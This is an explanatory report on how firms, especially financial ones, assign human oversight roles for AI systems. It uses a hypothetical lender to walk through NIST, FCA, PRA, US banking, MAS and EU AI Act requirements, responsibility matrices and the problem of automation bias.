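# Human oversight of AI inside firms: roles below senior management, ways of dividing decisions, and evidence that oversight works

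## What executive accountability settles and what it leaves open

Human oversight of AI is the work a firm assigns to people to detect harmful or mistaken behaviour by an AI system and correct or stop it. Lawmakers and regulators increasingly require firms to name one senior person who is accountable for what an AI system does. That person rarely looks at individual outputs. Other employees build the system, approve it for use, check what it produces, monitor it while it runs and switch it off when it goes wrong. The firm still has to decide who those employees are, what they may do, and how to tell whether they do it well.

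A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each one, and on an average day 50 of its recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful loan officer with all the facts would have decided the other way. Some of those 50 applicants face refusal even though they could afford the loan, while others face a debt they cannot repay. The lender's chief risk officer has signed a document accepting responsibility for the system, so the firm can name the person accountable for the harm if a regulator later asks.

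The executive's signature does not help anyone find the 50 wrong recommendations made each day. They look like the other 950, and a chief risk officer who sees a monthly report on the loan book cannot pick them out. Over 250 working days, they add up to 12,500. Whether anyone notices depends on how many people review the cases several levels further down, what they see, how long they have for each case, and whether they have the authority to disagree with the system.

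### Ways of placing a person near the decision

A human-AI configuration is the way a firm divides a task between people and an AI system. It specifies who proposes, who decides, who acts and who can intervene. At the lender, the AI proposes, and the firm chooses who fills the other roles. That choice determines what an overseer, meaning any person with an assigned part in human oversight, can hope to catch.

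In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. A loan officer at the lender would open each recommendation, check the application and either confirm or change the result before the customer hears anything. Such an officer is a reviewer, an overseer who checks individual outputs before they take effect. A person would review all 50 wrong recommendations, but may have very little time for each. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds per application. Ten reviewers would have almost five minutes per application, and each would see, on average, five wrong recommendations among 95 right ones.

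In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The lender's system would send out approvals and refusals directly, and a supervisor would follow the totals on a screen and could pause the system. If a data feed broke and the refusal rate jumped from 30% to 60%, the supervisor could see it within the hour. Scattered errors are harder to spot. If 25 of the 50 errors are wrongful refusals and 25 are wrongful approvals, the day's approval rate is the same as it would have been with no errors, and a supervisor who watches only that rate has no reason to act.

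Having a person review each decision does not guarantee that errors are caught either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong. A loan officer might have a payslip on screen showing £2,400 a month, read an AI summary that gives the applicant's income as £4,200, and approve the loan anyway. The customer would then have an unsuitable loan, even though the lender's records showed that a person had approved it.

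### Responsibility and roles in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats executive responsibility and the assignment of oversight work as separate matters in its AI Risk Management Framework. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists numbered outcomes under each. The distinction appears in two of the outcomes under "govern".

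Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. Under GOVERN 3.2, the organisation's policies and procedures "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for human-AI configurations and for oversight. The lender can achieve the first outcome in an afternoon by having its chief risk officer accept the responsibility in writing. The second takes longer because somebody has to write down who reviews, who monitors, who may pause the system and what skills each person needs.

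GOVERN 2.3 is still useful. If the loan officers discover that 5% of recommendations are wrong, they cannot decide among themselves whether the lender should accept that rate, pay for more reviewers or withdraw the system. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, describes what executives can do besides accepting responsibility. They can declare how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and they can delegate the power, resources and authorisation for risk management to each appropriate level of the management chain.

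The Playbook's suggestions under GOVERN 3.2 are more practical. NIST proposes that organisations write policies separating the roles of people who use, interact with or monitor AI systems, and set proficiency standards and training for operating and overseeing them. It also suggests that organisations track the risks and outcomes of each human-AI configuration, relate their configurations to their risk tolerance, and manage the known difficulties of human-AI teamwork and interface design. NIST offers questions for a firm's own documentation, including how far the firm has recorded the appropriate level of human involvement in AI-supported decisions and how it assesses whether staff have the skills, training and resources for their duties.

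NIST emphasizes the difference between people who oversee an AI system and people who use it. At the lender, one loan officer could easily be both. She uses the recommendations to get through her queue, and the firm also relies on her to notice when they are wrong. If her manager judges her by the number of applications she completes, time spent checking hurts her evaluation. A policy that only called her "the human in the loop" would hide this conflict. Defining the two roles separately would at least require the lender to decide how much of her day she should spend on each.

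In the Playbook, NIST uses "human-AI configurations" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean arrangements in which an organisation explicitly designates an AI system as a member of a mainly human team. Few lenders would describe a credit model that way, but the questions of who decides and who can intervene arise either way, so the wider meaning is more useful for firms.

The framework and the Playbook are voluntary, so no supervisor can penalise the lender merely for ignoring GOVERN 3.2. NIST lets organisations choose among the outcomes according to their needs and resources, and says that the actions are not a checklist. It is also revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. Following GOVERN 3.2 would still leave the practical details open, because the suggestions are mostly to establish policies. They don't specify how many reviewers 1,000 applications require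 or what share of the 50 errors reviewers should catch.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

In British finance, executive accountability has legal force under the Senior Managers Regime, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies as the regulator of financial firms' conduct. Sheldon Mills (2026) describes the regime in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review that the FCA's board commissioned. A firm assigns responsibility for each key area of its business to a named senior manager and applies to the FCA for approval of that person. A formal Statement of Responsibilities specifies what the manager answers for. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in that area, and the FCA can enforce conduct rules against the manager individually.

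The duty concerns the manager's own conduct. A lender's chief risk officer is in breach if she did not do what someone in her position could reasonably do to prevent breaches; a wrongly refused loan is not enough by itself. This makes the standard flexible enough to cover a technology its drafters did not have in mind. But the standard is only as clear as the shared understanding of which steps are reasonable, and there is little such understanding for AI.

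Mills gives a good reason for keeping responsibility personal. A firm racing to adopt AI might put growth above everything else and treat regulatory penalties as a business expense, but a manager who is personally accountable has less freedom to do so. The AI system cannot take any of the blame. Mills cites statements by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The regime therefore prevents one bad outcome, in which a firm blames its software and no person answers for the harm.

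In its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed the FCA to explain what the duty involves when a machine makes the decision. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee criticised regulators' "wait and see" approach and urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026. The committee wanted the guidance to explain what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well senior managers have to understand the AI systems they are responsible for.

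An answer on how well executives need to understand a model would help the lender's chief risk officer, who now has to guess whether she should be able to explain how the model weighs income against existing debt or only what it is for and how it can fail. It would not help her find the 50 errors, because she could know the model thoroughly and still never open an application it got wrong. But knowing the model can help her ask better questions of the people who review the applications, and make her less likely to accept "a human checks every case" as a complete answer.

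### Accountability as AI acts more independently

The FCA launched Mills's review in January 2026, a step that the law firm Ropes & Gray counted as part of an incremental response to AI. The review appeared in July, after 140 written submissions and several meetings and roundtables. It found that the Senior Managers Regime remains sound but becomes harder to apply as AI acts more independently. The firms that took part wanted clarity about how to comply with the existing model of accountability, and none argued for a different one.

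Mills describes how the difficulty varies across five human roles, from using AI as a tool to observing it act. Where AI assists a person, or recommends and the person decides, he judges the regime effective. When AI prepares an action and a person only authorises it, accountability stays clear but oversight becomes harder. When AI acts within set limits and a person monitors the results, he expects firms to have trouble producing evidence of meaningful human control.

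The lender could pass through all of these stages without changing its chief risk officer's Statement of Responsibilities. The same executive would answer for each stage, but there would be less and less evidence of what people had done. At first, a loan officer might weigh the AI's recommendation and write down her own reasons, which an investigator could later read. If the AI then drafted the whole decision for her to authorise, the main record might be a log of clicks, which would not show whether she had studied the case. If the lender finally let the system decide alone, there would be only a supervisor's monitoring record, with no human judgement on any single application.

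Mills names several causes. Some models are opaque, so a manager cannot readily see why they produced a result. Their performance can also drift over time, so an earlier test may not show how they behave now. And many firms depend on outside suppliers for models whose behaviour and updates they do not fully control, although the firm and its managers remain accountable for the outcome. Mills warns that together these could create a gap in which the regulator cannot identify who was responsible in practice, or in which the responsible person had no real means of control. He allows that the gap may be smaller than it looks, because future models could be less opaque and better tools for testing and continuous checking could make it easier for managers to take reasonable steps.

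These judgements come from consultation and analysis, and the review does not test them against a series of actual failures. The favourable verdict on recommending systems is also conditional, as Mills notes that accountability at that stage may require people to challenge the AI's output effectively. The lender in the example is at that stage, since its AI recommends and a person decides. If its loan officers accept nearly every recommendation unread, the system is close to autonomous in practice. The strain that Mills expects at higher levels of autonomy can therefore arise in a firm that never chose to give its AI more autonomy.

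Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and strengthen its expectations about evidence. Firms would monitor how their systems behave, continue testing after deployment, operate controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds, and have processes for responding to what they find. The FCA's board and executive decide whether to adopt these proposals.

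The FCA has since published two documents on the use of AI. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. In the opinion article *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer AI agents in financial services. AI agents are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. The regime itself is changing more slowly. On 24 April 2026, the FCA introduced a first set of amendments to reduce unnecessary burden, for instance by making criminal records checks valid for six months instead of three. Broader reform of the senior manager roles depends on legislation.

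### Three questions below the executive level

Every step Mills lists is work for someone other than the chief risk officer. To show that she had taken reasonable steps to address the 50 daily errors, she would need to know three things about her firm.

One open question is who has which duty. Someone has to run the system from day to day, someone who did not build it has to test it, and someone has to have the authority to stop it when the chief risk officer can't be reached. Another question is how the lender divides decisions between its staff and the AI. It might send a reviewer every application, only the refusals, or only the largest loans, and that choice determines which of the 50 a person checks.

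Executive accountability also leaves open how to show that the oversight works. With a log of 1,000 human approvals, the lender can show that the loan officers were present, but not how many of the 50 wrong recommendations they stopped. To work that out, it needs a way to identify wrong recommendations that does not depend on the officers' own approvals.

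## Who does what below the executive level

The lender's chief risk officer cannot build, test, check and monitor the loan system herself, so the firm has to divide that work among other people. Existing guidance helps only a little. *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, by Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues, examines what 18 sources on AI governance expect of leaders, engineers and operators. The sources list many actions for an organisation to take, but rarely name who should accept the risk that remains after all precautions, judge that a system is ready to launch, or suspend it. The four researchers work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and wrote for security-sensitive organisations, but their analysis covers the NIST framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which commercial firms also use. An earlier review they cite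 found that only five of 61 studies explicitly addressed who does what, when and how.

Eight roles cover the work at a firm like the lender. For each role, the firm must define the person's duties, the decisions they can make alone (their decision rights), and what they pass on to the others. A small firm can give several roles to one employee, as long as nobody tests or audits their own work.

### Owning, building and testing the system

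The system owner is the named manager who answers for one AI system's day-to-day use, performance and risks. At the lender, the head of loan operations is the natural choice, because his department uses the recommendations and employs the staff who check them. He updates the system's entry in the firm's model inventory, ensures there are enough reviewers, monitors the results and acts when they get worse. He can order changes or pause the system. He should not be able to approve its launch alone, because his department gains most from its use.

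The head of loan operations first hands over a written statement of purpose, which might limit the system to personal loans of up to £15,000. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies, recommends that development begin with such a statement and warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. If he later wanted recommendations on small business loans, he would need a new analysis before using the system for them.

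Developers build the system or configure one that the firm has bought. They choose data and methods, run the first tests and write down how the system works. Much of this takes judgement. For example, a lender has repayment records for past borrowers but not for people it refused, so a developer has to decide how to handle applicants who resemble them. Developers can settle technical questions like this one, but they should not decide how many wrong recommendations the lender will tolerate.

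When a firm buys its model, most of the developers work for the supplier, who may keep the code and training data secret. The US agencies still advise banks to understand a bought model's design and monitor its performance, which can be hard. The consultancy Oliver Wyman held a roundtable in October 2025 with heads of model risk from ten UK banks and building societies. Participants complained that many vendors and project teams came from outside banking and did not know a bank's processes or compliance expectations. The lender needs at least one employee who can question the supplier and judge the answers. Whoever builds the model gives the validator the test results, a description of the data and a list of known weaknesses, such as poor performance on self-employed applicants.

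A validator is a person or team, independent of the builders, who tests a system before and during use. The US agencies say validators and other critics of a model should provide "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get things changed. A validator at the lender could lack any of these. She might not know enough statistics to see that the test data were unrepresentative, she might share a bonus with the developers, or she might write an accurate report that nobody is required to respond to.

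The agencies now judge validation on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so a lender with only four data scientists can feasibly do it without a separate department. They also acknowledge that developers and validators can have conflicting incentives. These are hard to avoid in a small team. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies advise it to consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

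The validator sends her report to whoever approves the launch. A shorter version should also go to the people who will check the system's recommendations. A loan officer with five minutes per application can use that time much better if she knows that the system is unreliable on self-employed applicants.

### Checking cases and watching the system

The lender's reviewers are its loan officers. Each must assess the application and then confirm or change the AI's recommendation. An officer's main decision right is the override, the right to reject or change an AI output. She also needs the right to ask the applicant for another document or pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. Otherwise, she has to guess whenever the file is incomplete.

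A live overseer, such as a shift supervisor at the lender, watches the system as a whole and can pause it. She sees patterns that an individual officer would miss. If ten officers each correct a misread payslip on the same morning, each may think it is an isolated mistake, but the supervisor can recognise a fault in the software.

Both roles pass information back to the system owner. For each override, the officer records what the system recommended, what she decided and why. Thirty overrides in a week because the system misread income would give the owner a reason to send it back to its developers. In the US guidance, the agencies value this kind of feedback from a model's users and encourage business managers to question the model's methods when the results are unexpected.

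### Setting limits, auditing and approving

Risk and compliance staff set limits for the system owner and check that he stays within them. A risk analyst might propose that the lender suspend recommendations for any group of applicants if more than 8% of the recommendations for that group turn out wrong. A compliance officer would ask whether the refusals comply with consumer credit and equality law. These staff can demand an explanation or a correction, and can take disagreements to the owner's superiors. They report breaches to the committee that approved the system.

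Internal auditors check whether other staff have done the work the firm relies on them to do. The US agencies say that auditors would evaluate whether the firm's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but would generally not repeat development or validation. An auditor at the lender might pick 20 past pauses and find out who restarted the system each time, and on what evidence. She makes no operating decisions, because she would later have to audit them, and she reports to the board's audit committee so that the managers she criticises cannot suppress her findings.

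An AI governance committee includes people from the business, technology, risk and legal departments. It decides which systems may launch and on what conditions, settles disputes between system owners and risk staff, and sends the responsible executive any risks it has no authority to accept. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, recommended that banks use cross-functional forums of this kind to avoid gaps, according to Mondaq's *Managing artificial intelligence*.

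Committees can also make it unclear who is responsible. Participants in the Oliver Wyman roundtable warned against duplication between existing model risk committees and new AI forums. Even a single committee can approve a launch while each member assumes that another has read the validation report. The firm can reduce that risk by making the chair answer for the decision.

### The three lines

Many financial firms arrange these roles in three lines. The first line runs the activity and manages its risks, the second sets limits and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version of this model in 2020. At the lender, the system owner, developers, loan officers and shift supervisor belong to the first line, risk and compliance staff to the second, and auditors to the third. Validators usually belong to the second line,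 though some firms keep part of the testing in the first.

The loan officer is in the first line and works for the head of loan operations, who also wants the queue cleared by the evening. Her check can catch errors, but it is not independent in the way a validator's is. A firm that counts its reviewers as a second line overcounts its lines of defence by one.

The lender's first and second lines also overlap at the executive level, because the chief risk officer runs the second line and has accepted responsibility for the loan system itself. Her staff would therefore have to challenge a system she answers for, and an analyst might hesitate to recommend suspending it. The lender could leave her responsible for the limits and testing rules, and make the executive in charge of lending responsible for the system's results. If it keeps the present arrangement, the validator should at least be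 able to report directly to the board.

Jonas Schuett applied the three lines model to AI in 2023. Shrestha and colleagues see his work as progress towards more specialised roles but find that it does not clearly separate governing bodies, engineers and operators. Banks have had similar trouble separating the first two lines. At the Oliver Wyman roundtable, the heads of model risk said that teams needed to know whether the first line, the model risk department or a specialist validation unit should test AI outputs.

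### A responsibility matrix for the lender

The three lines are too coarse to specify whether a shift supervisor may switch off the loan system on a Saturday. Many firms use a responsibility matrix for questions like this, with decisions in rows, roles in columns and a letter in each cell. The responsible person (R) does the work, and the accountable person (A) answers for the result. Those consulted (C) give their views before the decision, and those informed (I) hear about it afterwards. Several people can be responsible for a decision, but only one should be accountable.

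For the lender, a reasonable matrix would look like this:

| Decision | System owner | Developer | Validator | Loan officer | Shift supervisor | Risk and compliance | Committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve launch | R | C | C | C | C | C | A |
| Change a threshold | A | R | C | I | I | C | I |
| Override a case | I | – | – | R, A | I | – | – |
| Pause the system | A | I | I | I | R | I | I |
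| Restart the system | R | C | C | I | C | C | A |
| Report an incident | C | C | I | I | C | R, A | I |

The table has no column for internal audit because auditors take none of these decisions. It has none for the chief risk officer either, because an "A" marks the person who answers inside the firm for one decision, while she remains answerable to the regulator for whether the whole arrangement is reasonable.

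The system owner prepares the case for launch, and the committee chair is accountable for approving it. Loan officers contribute to the decision because they know how long an application takes to read, which the developers may not. The chair is also accountable for the decision to restart the system, since that too means judging it fit to influence decisions about customers. The chair therefore needs a deputy who can act between meetings.

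A threshold is the score at which the recommendation changes. Suppose the system recommends refusing applicants whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. Raising the threshold to 10% would lead to more approvals and probably more bad debts. The owner can make that change after hearing from the validator and the risk department, but only within a range the committee has approved. Without that range, the owner could substantially change the system after launch through a series of small adjustments.

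Nobody has a "C" (consulted) in the row for pausing, so the supervisor acts first and tells the others afterwards. This is because a needless pause loses the lender some hours of work, while a delayed one could harm customers. For reporting, by contrast, compliance staff decide whether an event is serious enough to report to the regulator, and the head of compliance answers for that judgement. The system owner, who may be embarrassed by the event, supplies facts but has no veto.

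Filling in the cells is useful mainly because it exposes faults. Suppose the lender's first draft had made both the system owner and the head of credit risk accountable for threshold changes. The owner moves the limit to 10%, confident that credit risk would have objected to anything dangerous. The head of credit risk sees the notice and assumes that the owner has had the change tested. Both have acted understandably, but as a result nobody has checked the change.

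The lender could miss a second fault because the table looks correct. The supervisor has an "R" for pausing the system, but only the developers have the access rights to do it. The lender handles 125 applications an hour over an eight-hour day, so if she needs two hours to reach a developer, officers will see a faulty system's recommendations on 250 applications. The lender can detect this fault by asking her to pause the system during a drill.

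Access alone may not be enough. If an officer needs 20 minutes to decide an application without a recommendation, ten officers could decide 240 a day, and the other 760 would go into a backlog. A supervisor who expects a reprimand for the backlog will hesitate, whatever her letter in the table. The lender has to decide in advance to accept the delay, or keep extra staff available.

The first draft might also have left the restart row empty. A developer could then repair a broken data feed overnight and switch the recommendations back on without anyone checking that the repair worked. Or the lender might have made a team leader accountable for every override and required the leader to countersign it. The officer could then approve a recommendation by herself but would need the team leader's signature to reject it, and the leader would be accountable for the rejection without having read the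 file.

A responsibility matrix does not record the time, information or skill that a duty requires. Under every "R", the lender could add a note stating what the person can see, which controls they can operate and how much time they have. Without those notes, the lender can complete the matrix and still assign loan officers a task they cannot do.

### What banking supervisors and ISO require

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, set out its model risk principles in SS1/23. The principles have applied since May 2024 to banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA wants a senior manager to take overall responsibility for how a bank manages model risk. Below that level, it expects the bank to document the roles of those who own, develop, validate and use each model,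 and it expects internal audit to assess the arrangements.

A loan officer would count as a model user under SS1/23, because she relies on a model's output to make a business decision. The PRA does not define a separate role for finding errors in individual outputs. A bank could comply with every principle without deciding how many cases an officer should check in an hour. The PRA has been discussing how the principles apply to AI. According to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025), it held two sessions with chief risk officers in October 2025, and 21 firms took part.

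The model risk guidance SR 11-7 had shaped practice at US banks since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which describes effective challenge in the terms above (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the old guidance had no size threshold. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk.

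The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, calling them novel and rapidly evolving. If the lender were a large American bank, the guidance would cover only some of what the loan officer sees on screen. It would cover the statistical model that estimates the risk of default, but not a generative AI summary that misstated the applicant's income. The bank's general risk management should still deal with that summary.

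SR 11-7 asked banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out, since frequent or consistently successful overrides suggested that a model needed revision. SR 26-2 dropped this guidance. It encourages feedback from users and advises them to understand a model's limitations and supplement its output with other information. Even SR 11-7 treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model and did not ask banks to measure how many errors staff had missed.

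In November 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, issued a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence". Newsroom America reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks.

Singapore's guidelines, which MAS issued in final form on 7 October 2026, are broader and cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on capability and on controls over the life of a system take effect in October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS wants boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountability. It will consult firms in 2027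 on what further guidance they need for AI agents.

Under the draft guidelines that MAS put out for consultation in November 2025, firms would have to set roles across the business, technology and risk departments, and establish routes for escalating problems and reporting incidents, according to Waystone's *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Even firms that use little AI would need basic rules on ownership and internal checks. The draft also lists human oversight among the controls for the life of a system, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). If the final version keeps that control, firms have until October 2028 to put it in place. MAS leaves each firm to work out how to meet its expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use, so listing human oversight as a control does not settle who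 the overseer is or what that person may stop.

For firms outside banking, ISO/IEC 42001 is often the closest equivalent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards published this AI management standard in 2023, and a firm can hire an outside body to certify that it complies. The standard requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities, and the accompanying guidance lists human oversight among the areas that may need defined roles. As Shrestha and colleagues observe, the standard leaves the internal assignment to each organisation. The EU's AI Act is more specific about who must do what, but it mainly divides duties between the organisation that provides a system and the one that deploys it. A certified lender could still have a supervisor who lacks the access rights to pause its loan system, unless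 its own procedures or an auditor exposed the problem.

### What firms report and what the FCA found

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October 2026, come from its supervisory work, its contact with the industry and programmes in which firms test AI under its supervision. They explain how existing rules apply and do not add a new AI rulebook. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies governance and accountability as one of three main areas, alongside operational resilience and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The lawyers advise firms to compare each AI use with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready.

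*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk that firms will rely too heavily on the companies that supply their AI. For the lender, this strengthens the case for a system owner with enough knowledge and authority to challenge the supplier and test the system, rather than only forward the supplier's own test results to the committee.

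Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA may turn to supervision and enforcement over AI failings it has found at more than 200 financial companies. This is a prediction, and some of the lawyers making it sell advice on the subject. It is unclear from that number how many of the failings concerned human oversight.

Survey evidence on who is accountable is older. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, 84% of firms said they had an accountable person for their AI framework. For individual uses of AI, 72% said executive leadership was accountable, but most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. The survey doesn't show whether these were accountable for different decisions, which would be sensible, or all for the same one, which is the first fault in the lender's draft matrix.

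Bankers at the Oliver Wyman roundtable said some AI systems fell only partly within the remit of their model risk departments, so it was unclear who owned and monitored them. Firms also had an incentive to argue that a tool was not a model, because classifying it as one brought extra controls and cost. Several had hired significantly more staff to comply with SS1/23. Participants wanted to monitor the performance of people as well as models, with set triggers for escalating a problem. Ten firms are too few to represent the industry, but the participants were specialists in model risk, so firms with less practice are unlikely to find it easier to decide who owns a system.

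### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has settled these questions in advance, people tend to settle them after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the usual result in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human operator nearest to a failure in a highly automated system can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

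One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling. Much of the public story was about operator error, although the designers had given the operators a misleading display. She also discusses a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice.

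Elish chose these cases to explain a pattern, so they cannot show how often it occurs. But the lender's arrangements would make the pattern easy to repeat. Suppose each loan officer sees five wrong recommendations a day and corrects three. Over 250 working days she misses 500, all with her name on them. If a newspaper reports on one borrower who could not repay, the lender can point to the officer who approved the loan. The manager who gave her less than five minutes per application did not sign the file. Research cited by Shrestha and colleagues suggests that unclear roles allow more powerful people to push responsibility down to users, contractors and subordinates in this way.

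Operators can still be responsible for some failures. An officer who approves 100 applications without opening any has failed at her job. The usual reply to Elish's problem is that a firm must assign authority, time and information together with responsibility. Sarah Sterz and colleagues expressed a similar idea as four conditions in 2024, which Shrestha and colleagues summarise. An effective overseer needs the power to affect what the system does, access to the relevant facts, enough control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

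The loan officer can fail each condition for reasons unrelated to her character. She may lack power if the software lets her comment on a recommendation but not reject it. She may lack the facts if she sees the AI summary but not the payslip. She may be too tired to concentrate by the ninetieth application of the day, and a bonus for speed gives her a reason not to look for errors. She has almost no control over these four problems, but the system owner can change all of them.

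Shrestha and colleagues doubt that the conditions can be met in most cases where a person approves each output, because of automation bias and limited access to information. They did not measure this themselves. A firm can improve access to information, but automation bias is harder to remove. If it persists even under good working conditions, the firm should not count on reviewers to catch every error or blame them for the ones they miss. The system owner and the committee are responsible for those errors, because they chose the arrangement knowing its limits.

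The lender could judge its loan officers by the "reasonable steps" standard that British regulators apply to senior managers. It would ask whether a careful colleague with the same information on screen, the same five minutes and the same authority would have caught the mistake.

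## What the law asks of firms and their overseers

The EU's AI Act requires the provider, which supplies an AI system, to make human oversight possible, and the deployer, which uses the system, to assign people who can carry it out. A loan officer's work is divided in a similar way, since her employer gives her time and authority but what she sees on screen depends largely on whoever wrote the software. Data protection law gives customers extra rights when an important decision about them involved no real human judgement, so a firm has to know whether its reviewers are really deciding.

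The lender in the example is British, and the AI Act does not cover its loans to British customers. If it also has an Irish subsidiary, and both companies use a system from the same software supplier, the Act treats the supplier as the provider and the Irish subsidiary as the deployer. The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.

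The subsidiary cannot avoid these duties by having a loan officer approve every recommendation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

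### What the provider must build

The Commission publishes the Act in an online guide, with separate pages for *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

An overseer must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. To help, the supplier could list the kinds of applicants the system handles badly and give the shift supervisor a screen showing the hourly refusal rate.

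The loan officer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The supplier might add an on-screen warning not to rely too much on the recommendation, or it might change how she works by hiding the recommendation until she has recorded her own view. The Act does not specify which of these designs to use, and an officer who understands automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation.

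Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias, although deployers set the overseers' workloads and bonuses. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this division of responsibility as asymmetric and examine how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. An officer who sees "8%" beside an applicant's name needs to know whether it is the estimated chance of default or the chance that the recommendation is wrong.

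The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A system that only let the overseer add comments would not meet this requirement. Reversing an output is harder than rejecting it, because the customer may already have received the decision or even the money.

Finally, the supervisor must be able to intervene or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and the system must stop in a safe state. For the lender, a safe state could mean that unfinished applications wait in a queue for an officer. The software would not comply if it approved every application in progress when she pressed the button.

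These rules do not require a person to approve each loan. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement could be lawful if the supervisor can intervene effectively. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build the reject button and leave the Irish subsidiary to hire enough officers to use it.

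### What the deployer must supply

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these terms. For a loan officer, competence would presumably mean being able to assess an application without the system. Her training would cover the system's particular weaknesses, and her authority would let her reject a recommendation without a countersignature. Support might mean having enough colleagues that she has time to read the file.

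The subsidiary can organise its staff as it likes, as long as it carries out the oversight measures the supplier specifies and follows the instructions for use. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, such as a risk to fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities.

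If EU financial services law already regulates a firm's internal governance, the firm meets the general duty to monitor the system by complying with those rules. It must still assign overseers who are competent and have authority over the system.

Some firms seem to expect documents to be enough to prove human oversight. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams asked about oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The lender's responsibility matrix would be similarly weak evidence.

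### Instructions for use and the supplier's contract

Providers tell deployers how to oversee a system mainly through the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's intended purpose, its expected level of accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must describe any maintenance the system needs and the human oversight measures, including the technical features that help people interpret outputs.

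Suppose the supplier tested the system on 10,000 past applications and 9,500 of the recommendations were right. The instructions would give an accuracy of 95% and explain how the supplier measured it. The instructions would also have to describe how people should oversee the system, but Article 13 does not require a figure for how many of the 500 wrong recommendations a reviewer should catch.
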